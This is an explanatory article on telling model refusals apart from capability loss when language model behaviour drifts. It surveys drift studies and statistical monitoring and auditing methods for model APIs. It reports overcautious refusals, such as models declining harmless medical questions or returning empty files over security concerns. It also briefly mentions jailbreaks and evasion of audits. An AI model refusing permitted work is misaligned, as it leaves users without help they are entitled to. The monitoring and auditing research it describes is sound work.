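# Distinguishing refusal from capability loss when a language model's behaviour drifts

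## What it means for a model to refuse, to fail and to drift

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Most people use one that a company runs, either in a chat window or through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests. Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that providers update their models under unchanged names. A user may therefore get different answers this month from last month without any notice. If the new answers are worse, the model may have lost the ability to do the task, or it may have started to decline tasks that it could still do. Someone who sees only the answers has to work out which has happened.

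The problem became widely known in July 2023, through a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI had frozen one version of each model in March 2023 and another in June, and it offered all four through its API. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June versions. Their first draft covered mathematics, sensitive questions, writing code and visual puzzles. A revision that October added an opinion survey, a medical exam and several other tests. The main figures for GPT-4, from the two drafts together, were these:

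| Task | What the score counts | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? (500 primes) | Correct answers | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Is this number prime? (primes and composites) | Correct answers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Sensitive questions (100) | Direct answers | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion survey (1,506 questions) | Questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Programming problems (50) | Code that passes as returned | 52.0% | 10.0% |
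| The same code, extra text removed | Code that passes | 52.0% | 70.0% |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct answers | 86.6% | 82.4% |

GPT-4 had become more likely to decline. The researchers thought a model should not directly answer the 100 sensitive questions, so the fall in direct answers from 21% to 5% may count as an improvement. The survey questions came from ordinary public opinion polls, and the June version often replied to them that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 became slightly more willing to answer on both tests.

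The programming score fell because of formatting, not refusal. The prompt asked for code only, but the June version put formatting marks before and after its code, which made the testing site reject it. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version solved more problems than the March version had. Another of their tests asked for an answer inside square brackets. The June version used the brackets but capitalised the first letter of the answer, and compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5%.

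On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four points, less than the headlines suggested. But 12.2% of its answers differed between the two versions, so the June version had corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. The result about prime numbers got the most attention. Confino (2023), in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem…*, reported in Fortune that the model's accuracy on that task had fallen from 98% to 2%.

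### Behaviour and capability

Within the month, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a reply (*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, 2023) that the study had found a change in behaviour, which readers had mistaken for a loss of capability. Their main example was the prime-number test, in which all 500 numbers were prime. A model could have scored 100% by calling every number prime, or zero by calling every number composite, without doing any arithmetic.

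Narayanan and Kapoor therefore ran the missing half of the test, using 500 composite numbers from the same range. Each was the product of two primes, and they threw out any with a factor below 30 so that a model could not spot the answer from the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of these numbers prime as well. The June version called almost everything composite. This suggests that the update had changed the model's usual guess and that neither version was testing for primality. The March version would list the divisors it needed to try and then, without dividing, state that none of them worked. In one answer, which Chen and colleagues later printed, it went through the divisions for 4323, gave the result of dividing by 3 as 1441 with a remainder (there is none), and concluded that the number was prime.

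The revised study also added composites, and some of the fall remained on this fairer test, which complicates the reply a little. On a set split evenly between primes and composites, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The June version scored about that, but the March version scored 84.0%, too high for pure guessing. However, the revision's composites included numbers with small factors, like 4323, which are easier to identify as composite than the ones Narayanan and Kapoor kept.

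That remainder may not be a loss of ability. The prompt told the model to think step by step, but the June version mostly skipped the steps, and its average reply on the original 500 primes shrank from 821 characters to about 4. A second arithmetic task in the revision, counting the "happy" numbers in a given interval, isolates the effect. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits leads to 1. Without the instruction to work in steps, GPT-4 scored 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June. With the instruction, it scored 83.6% in March but only 35.2% in June, so most of the instruction's benefit had disappeared.

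Narayanan and Kapoor had a general reason to expect a model's behaviour to change while its capabilities stayed roughly constant. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months, is very expensive, and which companies do not repeat for the same model. Companies then shape its behaviour through fine-tuning, which is cheaper and which they redo regularly. Their expectation is reasonable, but it is not a measurement. An outsider cannot check what the company did to the model, and Chen and colleagues noted that fine-tuning for one purpose can have unexpected effects on other tasks. The reply showed that the study had no good evidence of lost capability, but it did not show that GPT-4 had lost none.

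Capability here means what a model can do under the best prompting conditions anyone has tried. The search for those conditions is called elicitation, and it may involve rewording the question, adding worked examples or asking for intermediate steps. In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor said of the GPT-4 result that slightly different prompts were now necessary to elicit the capability. Every measured capability is therefore a lower bound. The June version's measured capability on happy numbers is 35.2% until somebody finds a better prompt, and a run of failed prompts never quite proves that no better one exists.

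A refusal is a response that declines the task, whatever reason it gives. A failure is an attempt that comes out wrong. Refusals can hide a good deal. When Chen and colleagues wrapped their 100 sensitive questions in a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's restrictions, the March version of GPT-4 answered 78 of them directly instead of 21, and GPT-3.5 answered all 100 instead of 2. (The researchers recorded whether the model answered, not whether the answers were any good.)

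All of this work was black-box, meaning that it used only the model's inputs and outputs. Black-box measurement may also use token probabilities, which the model assigns to each possible next piece of text, where the provider returns them. Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can track changes there, an approach Kaplan describes as sensitive but unavailable to anyone who uses the model through an API. Asking the model whether it has changed does not help, because the same altered parameters produce its answer.

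The confusion of 2023 has come back with much stronger models. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested a model that Anthropic had released that June. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions, Fable 5 scored 79.7%, against 95.0% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It refused 222 questions and answered 96.6% of the rest correctly. The difficulty of the questions explains little of the gap, because all three comparison models correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 missed.

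In such a case, the refusal may not even have come from the model. Anthropic's documentation page *Refusals and fallback* describes safety classifiers that can decline a request and that harmless work in the life sciences can trigger. Okonkwo and colleagues could not tell from outside whether those classifiers were responsible. The documentation suggests that they probably were for many of the refusals, since replies in the study carried the same "refusal" code that Anthropic uses to mark a classifier's decision. "The model refuses" is therefore often shorthand for what the whole service does, and the service can change while the model stays the same. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced an update that sent about 85% fewer biology queries to a weaker model. A retest after that date might seem to show a large gain in medical knowledge even if the model's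 knowledge had not changed.

### Drift when the questions stay fixed

Before chatbots existed, engineers used the word "drift" for a different problem, in which a program stays the same but the conditions it operates in change. For example, a program might predict which hospital patients will develop sepsis, where *x* is a patient's measurements and *y* is the correct prediction. If older patients start to arrive, the distribution of inputs *p(x)* changes, which is called data drift. If a new treatment means that the same measurements no longer lead to sepsis, the relation *p(y | x)* changes, which is called concept drift. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) defines both terms.

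With a fixed set of test questions, by contrast, the questions and the answer key stay the same, and what changes is *q(r | x)*, the probability that the model gives response *r* to question *x*. Drift in this sense can be in any direction. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) explains that conventional medical models always degrade, because patients come to differ from the ones in the training data. A general language model is not trained for one task in one population, so the same decline is not inevitable, though its behaviour may still vary in ways that are hard to predict. A fixed answer key can also go out of date, for example on who holds an office or which drug is the first choice, and questions of that kind bring concept drift back into a test meant to exclude it.

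Drift across versions means that the same question, asked at the start of a new conversation, gets different responses on different dates. Providers often do not announce the change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks on 189 API endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve their models, that found 37 suspected changes in just over four months. Smaller signs are harder to interpret. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which the paper takes as a hint of a silent change to the service. The failure could also be chance, since models vary their answers from one request to the next. In the same trials, several Claude models returned empty data files because of security concerns, and a scorer that checks only for the right contents would record those refusals as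 failures.

A model's behaviour can drift within a conversation without any change to its parameters, because the earlier text affects its responses. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that refusals can shift over a long exchange in ways that single questions do not reveal. Persona drift, in which a model moves away from its assigned or default character, is another example. Drift within a conversation can occur together with drift between versions. Kaplan describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues held long conversations with ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart and under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour had reversed. Testers can keep drift within a conversation out of a comparison between versions by opening a new conversation for every question.

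### A fall from 304 to 237

In an invented example, a tester asks a model 400 fixed questions, each in a new conversation, and the model answers 304 of them correctly, or 76%. After a change to the service, the tester asks the same 400 questions and gets 237 correct answers, or just over 59%, which is 67 fewer than before.

The score would fall to 237 if the model could still do everything it could do before but declined 67 questions that it used to get right. It would also fall to 237 if the model attempted exactly the same questions as before and got 67 more of them wrong. Any mixture of the two could produce the same score, as could a change of format that stops the scoring program from recognising correct answers. The drop of 67 is also a net figure, so the model might have lost 90 correct answers and gained 23, much as GPT-4 did on a smaller scale in its medical exam. From the second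 score, the tester can tell only that 163 questions did not get a correct answer, and anywhere from none to all of those could be refusals. The tester has to go back to the responses to split the score into the share of questions attempted and the accuracy on those attempts.

What a user should try next depends on whether the model has refused or lost the ability. A refused request may succeed if the user rewords it or tries another model, and Anthropic's documentation recommends trying another model when a classifier has declined. Rewording won't help if the ability is gone, and it may not help much after a refusal either. Okonkwo and colleagues took 1,115 rare-disease cases that Fable 5 had refused and asked again in plainer terms, and the model answered only 104. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argued in 2023 that a capability that still exists in the model is of little use to someone whose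 prompt has stopped working.

An evaluator has to decide what a published score should measure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (DeepLearning.AI, 2026) reports that the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions when the older Opus 4.8 answered the ones Fable 5 refused. When refusals counted as failures, the score was 55.56%, and the model fell from second place to 94th. Neither number is Fable 5's own accuracy on the questions it attempted. Mistaking refusal for inability matters more when an evaluator is testing for dangerous abilities, because it makes the model look safer than it is, and the next jailbreak may get past the refusal.

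Some falls are intended, as the fall on sensitive questions in 2023 may have been, but the developer has to repair those that are faults. If safeguards have begun to block harmless requests, the developer can adjust them, as Anthropic did in August 2026. If fine-tuning has damaged the model's abilities, the developer has to train it further or return to the earlier version. A developer who mistook lost ability for excessive caution would loosen the safeguards and get more attempted answers, many of them wrong.

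## Watching a series of scores for a change

The tester in the invented example knew when the service had changed and could compare two complete runs of 400 questions. Someone who watches a model for months usually doesn't know when it might have changed. They have to judge from a daily stream of right and wrong answers whether the model's accuracy is still 76%. Factory inspectors had this problem long before language models. They wanted to find out quickly when a machine had started performing worse, without stopping the production line over ordinary variation.

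Detection delay and false alarm rate measure how well a monitoring method detects a change. Detection delay is the number of observations between the change and the alarm. The false alarm rate is how often the alarm goes off when nothing has changed. Statisticians usually express it as an average run length, the average number of observations before the first false alarm. Raising the alarm threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower, so the tester has to balance the two.

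### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

The statistician E. S. Page published CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", in 1954. To use it on right and wrong answers, the tester picks a baseline accuracy and a design alternative, which is the lower accuracy that the chart should be good at detecting. Each answer then gets a score, the logarithm of how much more likely that answer is under the alternative than under the baseline. With a baseline of 0.76 and an alternative of 0.66, a right answer scores ln(0.66/0.76) = −0.141. A wrong or refused answer scores ln(0.34/0.24) = +0.348. The tester adds up the scores *z* but never lets the sum fall below zero:

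*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ)

The alarm goes off when *S* reaches a threshold *h*. Without the floor at zero, months of good answers would make *S* so negative that only a long run of bad answers could set off the alarm.

While the accuracy stays at 0.76, the average score is about −0.024 per question, and the sum keeps dropping back to zero. If the accuracy falls to 0.5925 (237 out of 400), the average becomes 0.5925 × (−0.141) + 0.4075 × 0.348, or about +0.058. The sum then reaches a threshold of 5 after roughly 86 questions, less than a quarter of the way through the second run.

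| Threshold | Questions to detect a fall to 0.5925 | Questions between false alarms at 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | about 900 |
| 4 | 69 | about 2,600 |
| 5 | 86 | about 7,400 |
| 6 | 103 | about 20,000 |

The delays are the threshold divided by the average gain per question, and the run lengths come from an approximation that treats each climb from zero as independent of earlier ones. Each extra unit of threshold adds about 17 questions to the delay but makes false alarms nearly three times rarer, so for a fall this large, a high threshold prevents many false alarms with little added delay.

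Small drops in accuracy are much harder to detect. The average score is positive only when accuracy is below about 71.2%, so the sum would still tend to drift downwards if the model slipped from 76% to 72%. An alarm would eventually come by chance, after about 800 questions. A tester who cares about a four-point loss needs a design alternative closer to the baseline and has to accept a longer wait.

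If the hard questions always come last, the sum will climb at the end of every run, so the tester should shuffle the questions before each run.

### Methods that learn the baseline as they go

CUSUM needs a baseline in advance. The Page-Hinkley test, a close relative, estimates it from the stream. Let *x* be 1 for an answer that is not right and 0 for one that is. The test subtracts from each *x* the average so far and a small tolerance δ, adds up the results, and compares the total with its lowest value to date:

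*m*ₜ = Σ (*x*ᵢ − x̄ᵢ − δ), with an alarm when *m*ₜ − min(*m*) > λ

Wrong answers that arrive after a change raise the average, so later wrong answers add less to the sum, and a slow enough decline may never set off the alarm. If the average were instead fixed at 0.24, a tolerance of 0.048 and a threshold λ of 10.2 would reproduce the CUSUM chart above exactly, because the two sums would differ only in scale.

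The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks a program's error rate. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, designed it for programs that keep learning from new examples, whose error rate should fall as long as conditions stay the same. After *i* examples, the method calculates the error rate so far, *p*ᵢ, and its standard deviation, *s*ᵢ = √(*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)/*i*). It stores the values from the point where *p* + *s* was lowest as *p*min and *s*min. It issues a warning when *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ reaches *p*min + 2*s*min and declares drift at *p*min + 3*s*min. The program then discards everything from before the warning and learns again from the examples since.

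In one of Gama and colleagues' artificial tests, the correct classifications reversed partway through. A neural network ended with an error rate of 48.9% without DDM and 1.9% with it. On Australian electricity prices, DDM cut a decision tree's error in predicting the last day from 18.7% to 10.4%. They also ran DDM on census data in which nothing should have drifted, and it never signalled a change. That is encouraging, but one dataset is weak evidence about false alarms.

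A language model behind an API does not relearn from the tester's questions, but the alarm rule still works on its answers. After 400 questions with 96 misses, *s* is 0.021 and the drift level is 0.304. If accuracy then fell to 0.5925, DDM would signal drift after about 145 more questions. If the fall came after 4,000 questions at the old accuracy, DDM would need about 355 more, because the error rate averages the new misses with a longer history. DDM also tracks only the overall error rate, so it cannot detect a change in which the model misses more questions of one kind and equally fewer of another.

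ADWIN, or adaptive windowing, drops old results once they stop matching the new ones. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, wanted to spare the user from guessing how fast change would come. The method keeps a window of recent results and tries cutting it in two at different points. If the averages of the older part and the newer part differ by more than a threshold, it declares a change and discards the older part. For parts of *n*₀ and *n*₁ results, *n* in all, the basic threshold is

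ε = √( ln(4*n*/δ) / 2*m* ), where 1/*m* = 1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁

Here δ is the chance of a false alarm that the user will accept. With 400 results before the change, 400 after it and δ at 0.05, the threshold is 0.166. The accuracy in the example fell by 0.1675, so ADWIN would barely detect the drop by the end of the second run. It is slow because it doesn't assume a known baseline or a particular size or direction of change. A longer history makes the older average more certain, so with 4,000 earlier results ADWIN would need about 240 new ones. δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each step separately, so the chance of at least one still grows over a long watch.

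Monitors in practical use often follow simpler rules than any of these. Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, describe one at the American retailer Target. Every four hours, a language model acting as a judge scores another system's product recommendations from 1 to 10. The monitor issues a warning if the average score drops 1.5 points below the previous week's, or if the share of bad recommendations rises by 15 percentage points. To catch slow decline, it also compares the last week with the last month. Scores could drop because the recommendations got worse or because the judge was updated without notice, so the team intends this check to be used alongside regular rescoring of a fixed set of examples. The operators chose the thresholds by judgement, and Nesen and colleagues say they have not yet measured the detection delay or the rate of false alerts.

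### Separate charts for refusals and errors

The CUSUM alarm after 86 questions would look the same whether the model had begun to refuse or to make mistakes, because a refusal and a wrong answer each add 0.348 to the sum. The tester can distinguish the two by running two charts on the same answers. One tracks refusals among all the questions, and the other tracks accuracy on the questions the model attempted.

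Suppose that before the change the model attempted 380 of the 400 questions, or 95%, and got 304 of those right, or 80%. The refusal chart could use a baseline of 5% and a design alternative of 15%, so that a refusal adds 1.099 and an attempt adds −0.111. For accuracy on attempts, a baseline of 80% and an alternative of 70% give −0.134 for a right answer and +0.405 for a wrong one. Two quite different changes could then produce the same score of 237:

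| | Mostly more refusals | Only more errors |
|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | 300 | 380 |
| Right answers | 237 | 237 |
| Accuracy on attempts | 79% | 62.4% |
| Combined chart reaches 5 | after about 86 questions | after about 86 questions |
| Refusal chart reaches 5 | after about 26 questions | tends back to zero |
| Accuracy chart reaches 5 | tends back to zero | after about 76 questions |

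The separate charts detect a change sooner and show which kind it is. Detection speeds up most for refusals, because frequent refusals from a model that rarely refused before are strong evidence of a change. Two charts also produce false alarms about twice as often as one. Raising both thresholds by ln 2, or about 0.7, roughly offsets this but delays detection by about 4 questions on the refusal chart and 10 on the other.

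An alarm on the accuracy chart does not prove that the model has lost ability. If the model refused 67 questions that it used to get right and changed nothing else, it would attempt 313 questions and get 237 right. Its accuracy on attempted questions would fall from 80% to 75.7% only because it declined questions that it could answer. The charts also depend on correct labelling of refusals.

### Testing by betting

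A tester who runs an ordinary significance test after every batch of answers, and stops at the first positive result, will raise false alarms far more often than the test's nominal 5%, because each test is another chance of a false positive. Testing by betting avoids this problem. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each answer, bets that the model has become worse. If it has not, the odds are fair or worse than fair for the gambler, so large winnings are evidence of a change.

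Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, give a general formula for the gambler's wealth when each result produces a loss *z* between 0 and 1 and the average loss should not exceed ε:

*W*ₜ = Π (1 + λᵢ(*z*ᵢ − ε))

The gambler can change the stake λ from one answer to the next, but must set it using only past answers and keep it small enough never to go broke. In the example, a right answer has a loss of 0, any other answer has a loss of 1, and ε is 0.24. A stake of 0.548 multiplies the wealth by 0.868 after a right answer and by 1.417 after any other. The logarithms of these multipliers are −0.141 and +0.348, which are the CUSUM scores.

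The tester rejects the hypothesis of no decline when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For α = 0.05, the threshold is 20. Ville's inequality (1939) guarantees that if nothing has changed, the chance of the wealth *ever* reaching 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose a gambler stops on reaching 20. If the gambler reached 20 more than one time in 20, the average final wealth would exceed the starting stake of 1, which is impossible at fair odds. Because the bound covers the whole history of the wealth, the tester may check it after every answer and stop at any point. Statisticians call a wealth process with this property an e-process.

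If betting began just as the accuracy fell to 0.5925, the wealth would typically reach 20 after about 51 questions. The gambler would not need to know the size of the fall beforehand, because the stake can adapt to the answers.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built an audit on this principle. The auditor sends each prompt to both the original model and the current one, and a scoring program gives each response a number between 0 and 1, for example for how toxic it is. A small neural network, trained only on earlier batches, learns a function φ that separates the old model's scores from the new model's. When the next pair of scores arrives, *b* from the old model and *b′* from the new one, the wealth is multiplied by

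(1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b′*)) / e^ε

The term ε is a tolerance. When ε is zero, the test will eventually detect any difference the network can learn between the two distributions of scores. A larger ε shrinks every payoff, so the wealth tends to grow only if the models differ by more than ε, where the difference is the largest average gap in φ that any permitted network could produce. If the score records only whether the model refused, this difference equals the gap in refusal rates times a constant, and an auditor could set ε to ignore a change of, say, two percentage points.

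To test the strict version, the researchers fine-tuned three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral) to remove their safety training, saving ten altered versions of each. They scored outputs for toxicity, set α to 0.05, and ran the test 48 times on each version with up to 2,000 prompts per run. The test raised an alarm in almost 80% of runs even on the Llama versions closest to the original, and it needed fewer prompts for the more heavily altered ones. When they compared each original model with itself using different random seeds, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

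They then tried the tolerance on Llama models that they had fine-tuned for unrelated tasks. They set ε to 0.0038, the distance between the original model and the same model under different sampling settings. With 4,000 prompts, the test flagged all five fine-tuned models every time. As they raised ε towards a model's true distance from the original, the test detected the change less often, as it should. One of the five, whose training tasks included describing code in words and detecting stereotypes, had become more toxic than a comparison model deliberately trained to refuse less.

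The number of prompts needed depends heavily on the size of the change. In a translation experiment, the researchers set ε to the difference that adding worked examples to the prompt made to Llama's scores. The test then distinguished Llama from Aya-23-8B, a stronger multilingual model, in nearly every run after only 100 samples. But the gap between the models was large, with average scores of 0.168 for Llama and 0.297 for Aya on a standard translation measure. A provider's routine update may well cause a much smaller change.

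Richter and colleagues warn that the test will probably miss changes confined to rare inputs, such as a hidden trigger. It also needs a way to score the behaviour in question, which for deception is still an open problem. And it needs the old model's responses. If the provider has withdrawn the old version, the auditor must have saved them. (Tests that compare whole output distributions can do without behaviour scores, but they answer the narrower question of whether the model is still the same one.)

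### When nobody knows the date of the change

A single gambler who starts too early loses wealth that must be won back after the change. With the fixed stake above, 400 questions at the old accuracy would typically cut the gambler's wealth to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting value. After accuracy fell to 0.5925, the gambler would need about 213 questions to reach 20, instead of 51. The formula of Timans and colleagues keeps its guarantee whether the change is sudden or gradual. A gambler can lose less by staking little while the model does well, but letting new gamblers join helps more.

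Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, do this by starting a new game, with a new unit of wealth, at every observation. The tester can then watch either the total wealth of all the gamblers, a method known as Shiryaev-Roberts, or the wealth of the richest, which gives CUSUM. The total is easy to keep up to date:

*M*ₜ = (1 + *M*ₜ₋₁)(1 + λₜ*r*ₜ)

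where *r* is the return on the latest bet. If the alarm goes off at 1/α, the average run length without a change is at least 1/α. This is a weaker promise than Ville's inequality, since a monitor of this kind will sooner or later raise a false alarm, and the guarantee concerns only how often. It can also be very conservative. A CUSUM threshold of 5 corresponds to a wealth of e⁵, or 148, so the theory promises at least 148 questions between false alarms on average, whereas the right-and-wrong chart above actually gets about 7,400.

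The researchers wanted to monitor text and images, where there may be no right answers and nobody knows in advance what will change. Their betting method therefore keeps updating a guess about what has changed and bets on it. They use a small calibration set from before the change to estimate the normal return on these bets. The guarantee holds strictly only in the limit as that set grows, but 30 examples were enough in their experiments.

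In one experiment, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. One monitor used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the reviews, and it soon produced one about ambiance. It detected the change almost as fast as a monitor that had been given the difference between the old and new reviews in advance, and faster than all the others. A fixed monitor did poorly even though the researchers had pointed it at ambiance, apparently because the sample texts they wrote for it did not capture the change well.

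The same approach worked on a real update at the University of California, San Francisco, where AI software drafts clinical notes for doctors to correct. The adaptive monitors again detected the change faster than the fixed ones. This time, numerical summaries of the text worked better than the proposed questions, perhaps because the update had altered the structure of the whole note. The questions still helped diagnose the change, showing that doctors now spent less effort restructuring the drafts and removing unnecessary material, which matched what many doctors reported.

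Zhou and colleagues caution that a language model may pick out something that is only correlated with the real cause. An alarm about a change in the text also does not show whether the answers became more or less accurate. Quality measures that use no answer key can even rise while accuracy falls.

### Choosing which answers to check

Measuring accuracy requires correct labels, and people may have to supply them unless the questions are multiple-choice. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, ask how a developer can judge an update with as few human labels as possible. Their method, SOLD, compares two known versions of a model on the same pool of questions. A question scores +1 if only the new version gets it right, −1 if only the old version does and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the change in accuracy, which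 in the invented example is −67/400, or about −0.17.

SOLD decides whether a model's accuracy has improved, worsened or stayed within a tolerance. Questions that both versions answered identically need no label. For the rest, a judge estimates the probability of each outcome, and the method uses these estimates to choose which question a person should check next. It runs four betting tests, one against each of the hypotheses that could rule out a verdict. To reject its hypothesis, each test needs a wealth of 2/α rather than 1/α, which keeps the overall chance of a wrong verdict at or below α whenever the labelling stops.

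Checking the questions on which the judge is least certain works badly with betting. Neyman allocation, a standard method for making the estimate as precise as possible, does roughly this. Suppose the judge is 99% sure that only the new version got a question right. Neyman allocation will rarely select that question, and to keep the estimate unbiased, a rarely selected question has to count heavily when it is selected. If the judge turned out to be wrong, the loss could ruin the gambler. Every stake must therefore stay small, and the wealth grows slowly even if the judge never makes such a mistake. SOLD instead selects each question with a probability at least proportional to how far its outcome could fall below the judge's prediction.

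The researchers replayed four real model updates on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. On average, checking questions at random without a judge took 5.4 times as many labels as SOLD, and Neyman allocation took 9.5 times as many. Random selection with the judge's help took only 1.36 times as many, so most of the saving over unaided checking came from having a good judge. None of the 9,600 MMLU-Pro runs reached a wrong verdict.

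The number of labels needed also depends on how often the two versions disagree. In simulations with pools of 3,000 questions, SOLD needed 23 to 159 labels when the versions gave different answers to only 450 of the questions, and 128 to 1,535 when every pair of answers differed, as free-text answers usually do.

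## Testing whether an API still serves the same model

A tester can also compare the API's current outputs with a reference sample and test whether one model could have produced both. This requires no scoring, so the tester doesn't need an answer key or a definition of refusal. The reference sample can come from the same API at an earlier date or, for an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), from a trusted copy. Comparison with a trusted copy shows whether the provider serves the model it advertises. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that much of the research has concerned providers who swap one model for another. An endpoint can also drift while its provider still considers it the same model.

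Providers have ordinary reasons to alter a model. The most common alteration in this research is quantisation, which makes a model cheaper to run by storing its parameters at lower numerical precision, such as 8 or 4 bits each instead of 16.

### Comparing two samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the problem as a two-sample test. Let *P* be the reference model's distribution of replies, *Q* the API's, and π the distribution of prompts that the tester cares about. The hypotheses are

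H₀: π(*x*)*P*(*y* | *x*) = π(*x*)*Q*(*y* | *x*) for every prompt *x* and reply *y*

H₁: the two sides differ for at least some *x* and *y*

Long replies almost never repeat word for word, so counting identical replies reveals very little. The test needs a kernel, a measure of how similar two replies are. Gao and colleagues chose a simple one that counts the positions at which two replies have the same token (a word or piece of a word):

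*k*(*y*, *y*′) = Σᵢ 1{*y*ᵢ = *y*′ᵢ}

They then estimated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity within each sample with the similarity between the samples, always for replies to the same prompt:

MMD = E[*k*(*p*, *p*′)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q*′)] − 2E[*k*(*p*, *q*)]

Here *p* and *p*′ are replies from the reference, and *q* and *q*′ are replies from the API. Suppose two reference replies agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two API replies, but a reference reply and an API reply agree at only 9. The MMD is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If nothing had changed, all three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

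A permutation test shows whether an MMD of 6 is larger than chance would produce. The tester pools the old and new replies, splits them at random into two groups, and recalculates the MMD, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these splits with an MMD at least as large as the original. The tester rejects H₀ if the p-value is below a chosen level, usually 5%.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on five open models that they had quantised or watermarked (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the text). They collected 10 replies of up to 50 tokens to each of 25 prompts, which asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage. The median power, or chance of detecting a change, was 77.4%, although the test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit versions. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when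 the examples were code and the prompts were from Wikipedia. It distinguished different models every time, except for some pairs within Meta's Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

### Ranking replies against a trusted copy

The MMD test sends each prompt several times, so a dishonest provider could recognise the repeats and answer them with the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoided this by sending 100 ordinary user requests once each. The tester also generates 100 replies to each prompt from a trusted copy of the model run locally. Each reply's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks when the trusted copy's vocabulary is ordered from most to least likely, so less likely tokens raise the score.

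The tester then works out where the API's reply falls among the 100 local ones:

*r* = (local replies with a lower score + *U* × local replies with the same score) / 100

*U* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the API serves the same model, its reply is equally likely to land anywhere among the local replies, so the values of *r* should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises test sorts the *n* values and measures how far they depart from an even spread:

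ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σᵢ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎)²

To imitate a provider who swaps models only some of the time, the researchers varied the share of replies that came from the altered model from none to all, and averaged each test's power over that range. A test that detects nothing would score about 0.05, because it raises false alarms 5% of the time. For 4-bit versions of three small models, the rank test scored between 0.39 and 0.64, and the MMD test, with the same number of API requests, scored between 0.21 and 0.63. For 8-bit versions, neither test scored above 0.16. Both did far better when the provider had secretly added jailbreaking instructions before the user's request, the rank test scoring 0.86 to 0.90 and the MMD test 0.75 to 0.82. The rank test also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through them.

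As a control, Zhu and colleagues compared each model with the same model running on a different type of GPU. The rank test detected a difference in 6% to 9% of runs and the MMD test in 8% to 14%, somewhat above the intended 5%.

The rank test needs the trusted copy's token probabilities, so *AgentProv* (2026) classes it as grey-box rather than black-box. An outsider cannot use the test on a closed model such as GPT or Claude.

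### Watching a single token

Neither test is cheap enough to run every hour on many services. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reduces the request to the letter "x" and the reply to one token, but records the probabilities behind that token. APIs that offer this return the logarithms of the probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. The figures fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the method takes ten replies from each date, averages each token's log probability *a*ᵢ, and calculates the mean difference over the *n* tokens seen:

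*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |ā₁ᵢ − ā₂ᵢ|

A permutation test again shows whether *S* is larger than expected by chance. One letter can be enough to detect an update because fine-tuning and quantisation typically change all of a model's parameters, which shifts its probabilities even on unrelated prompts.

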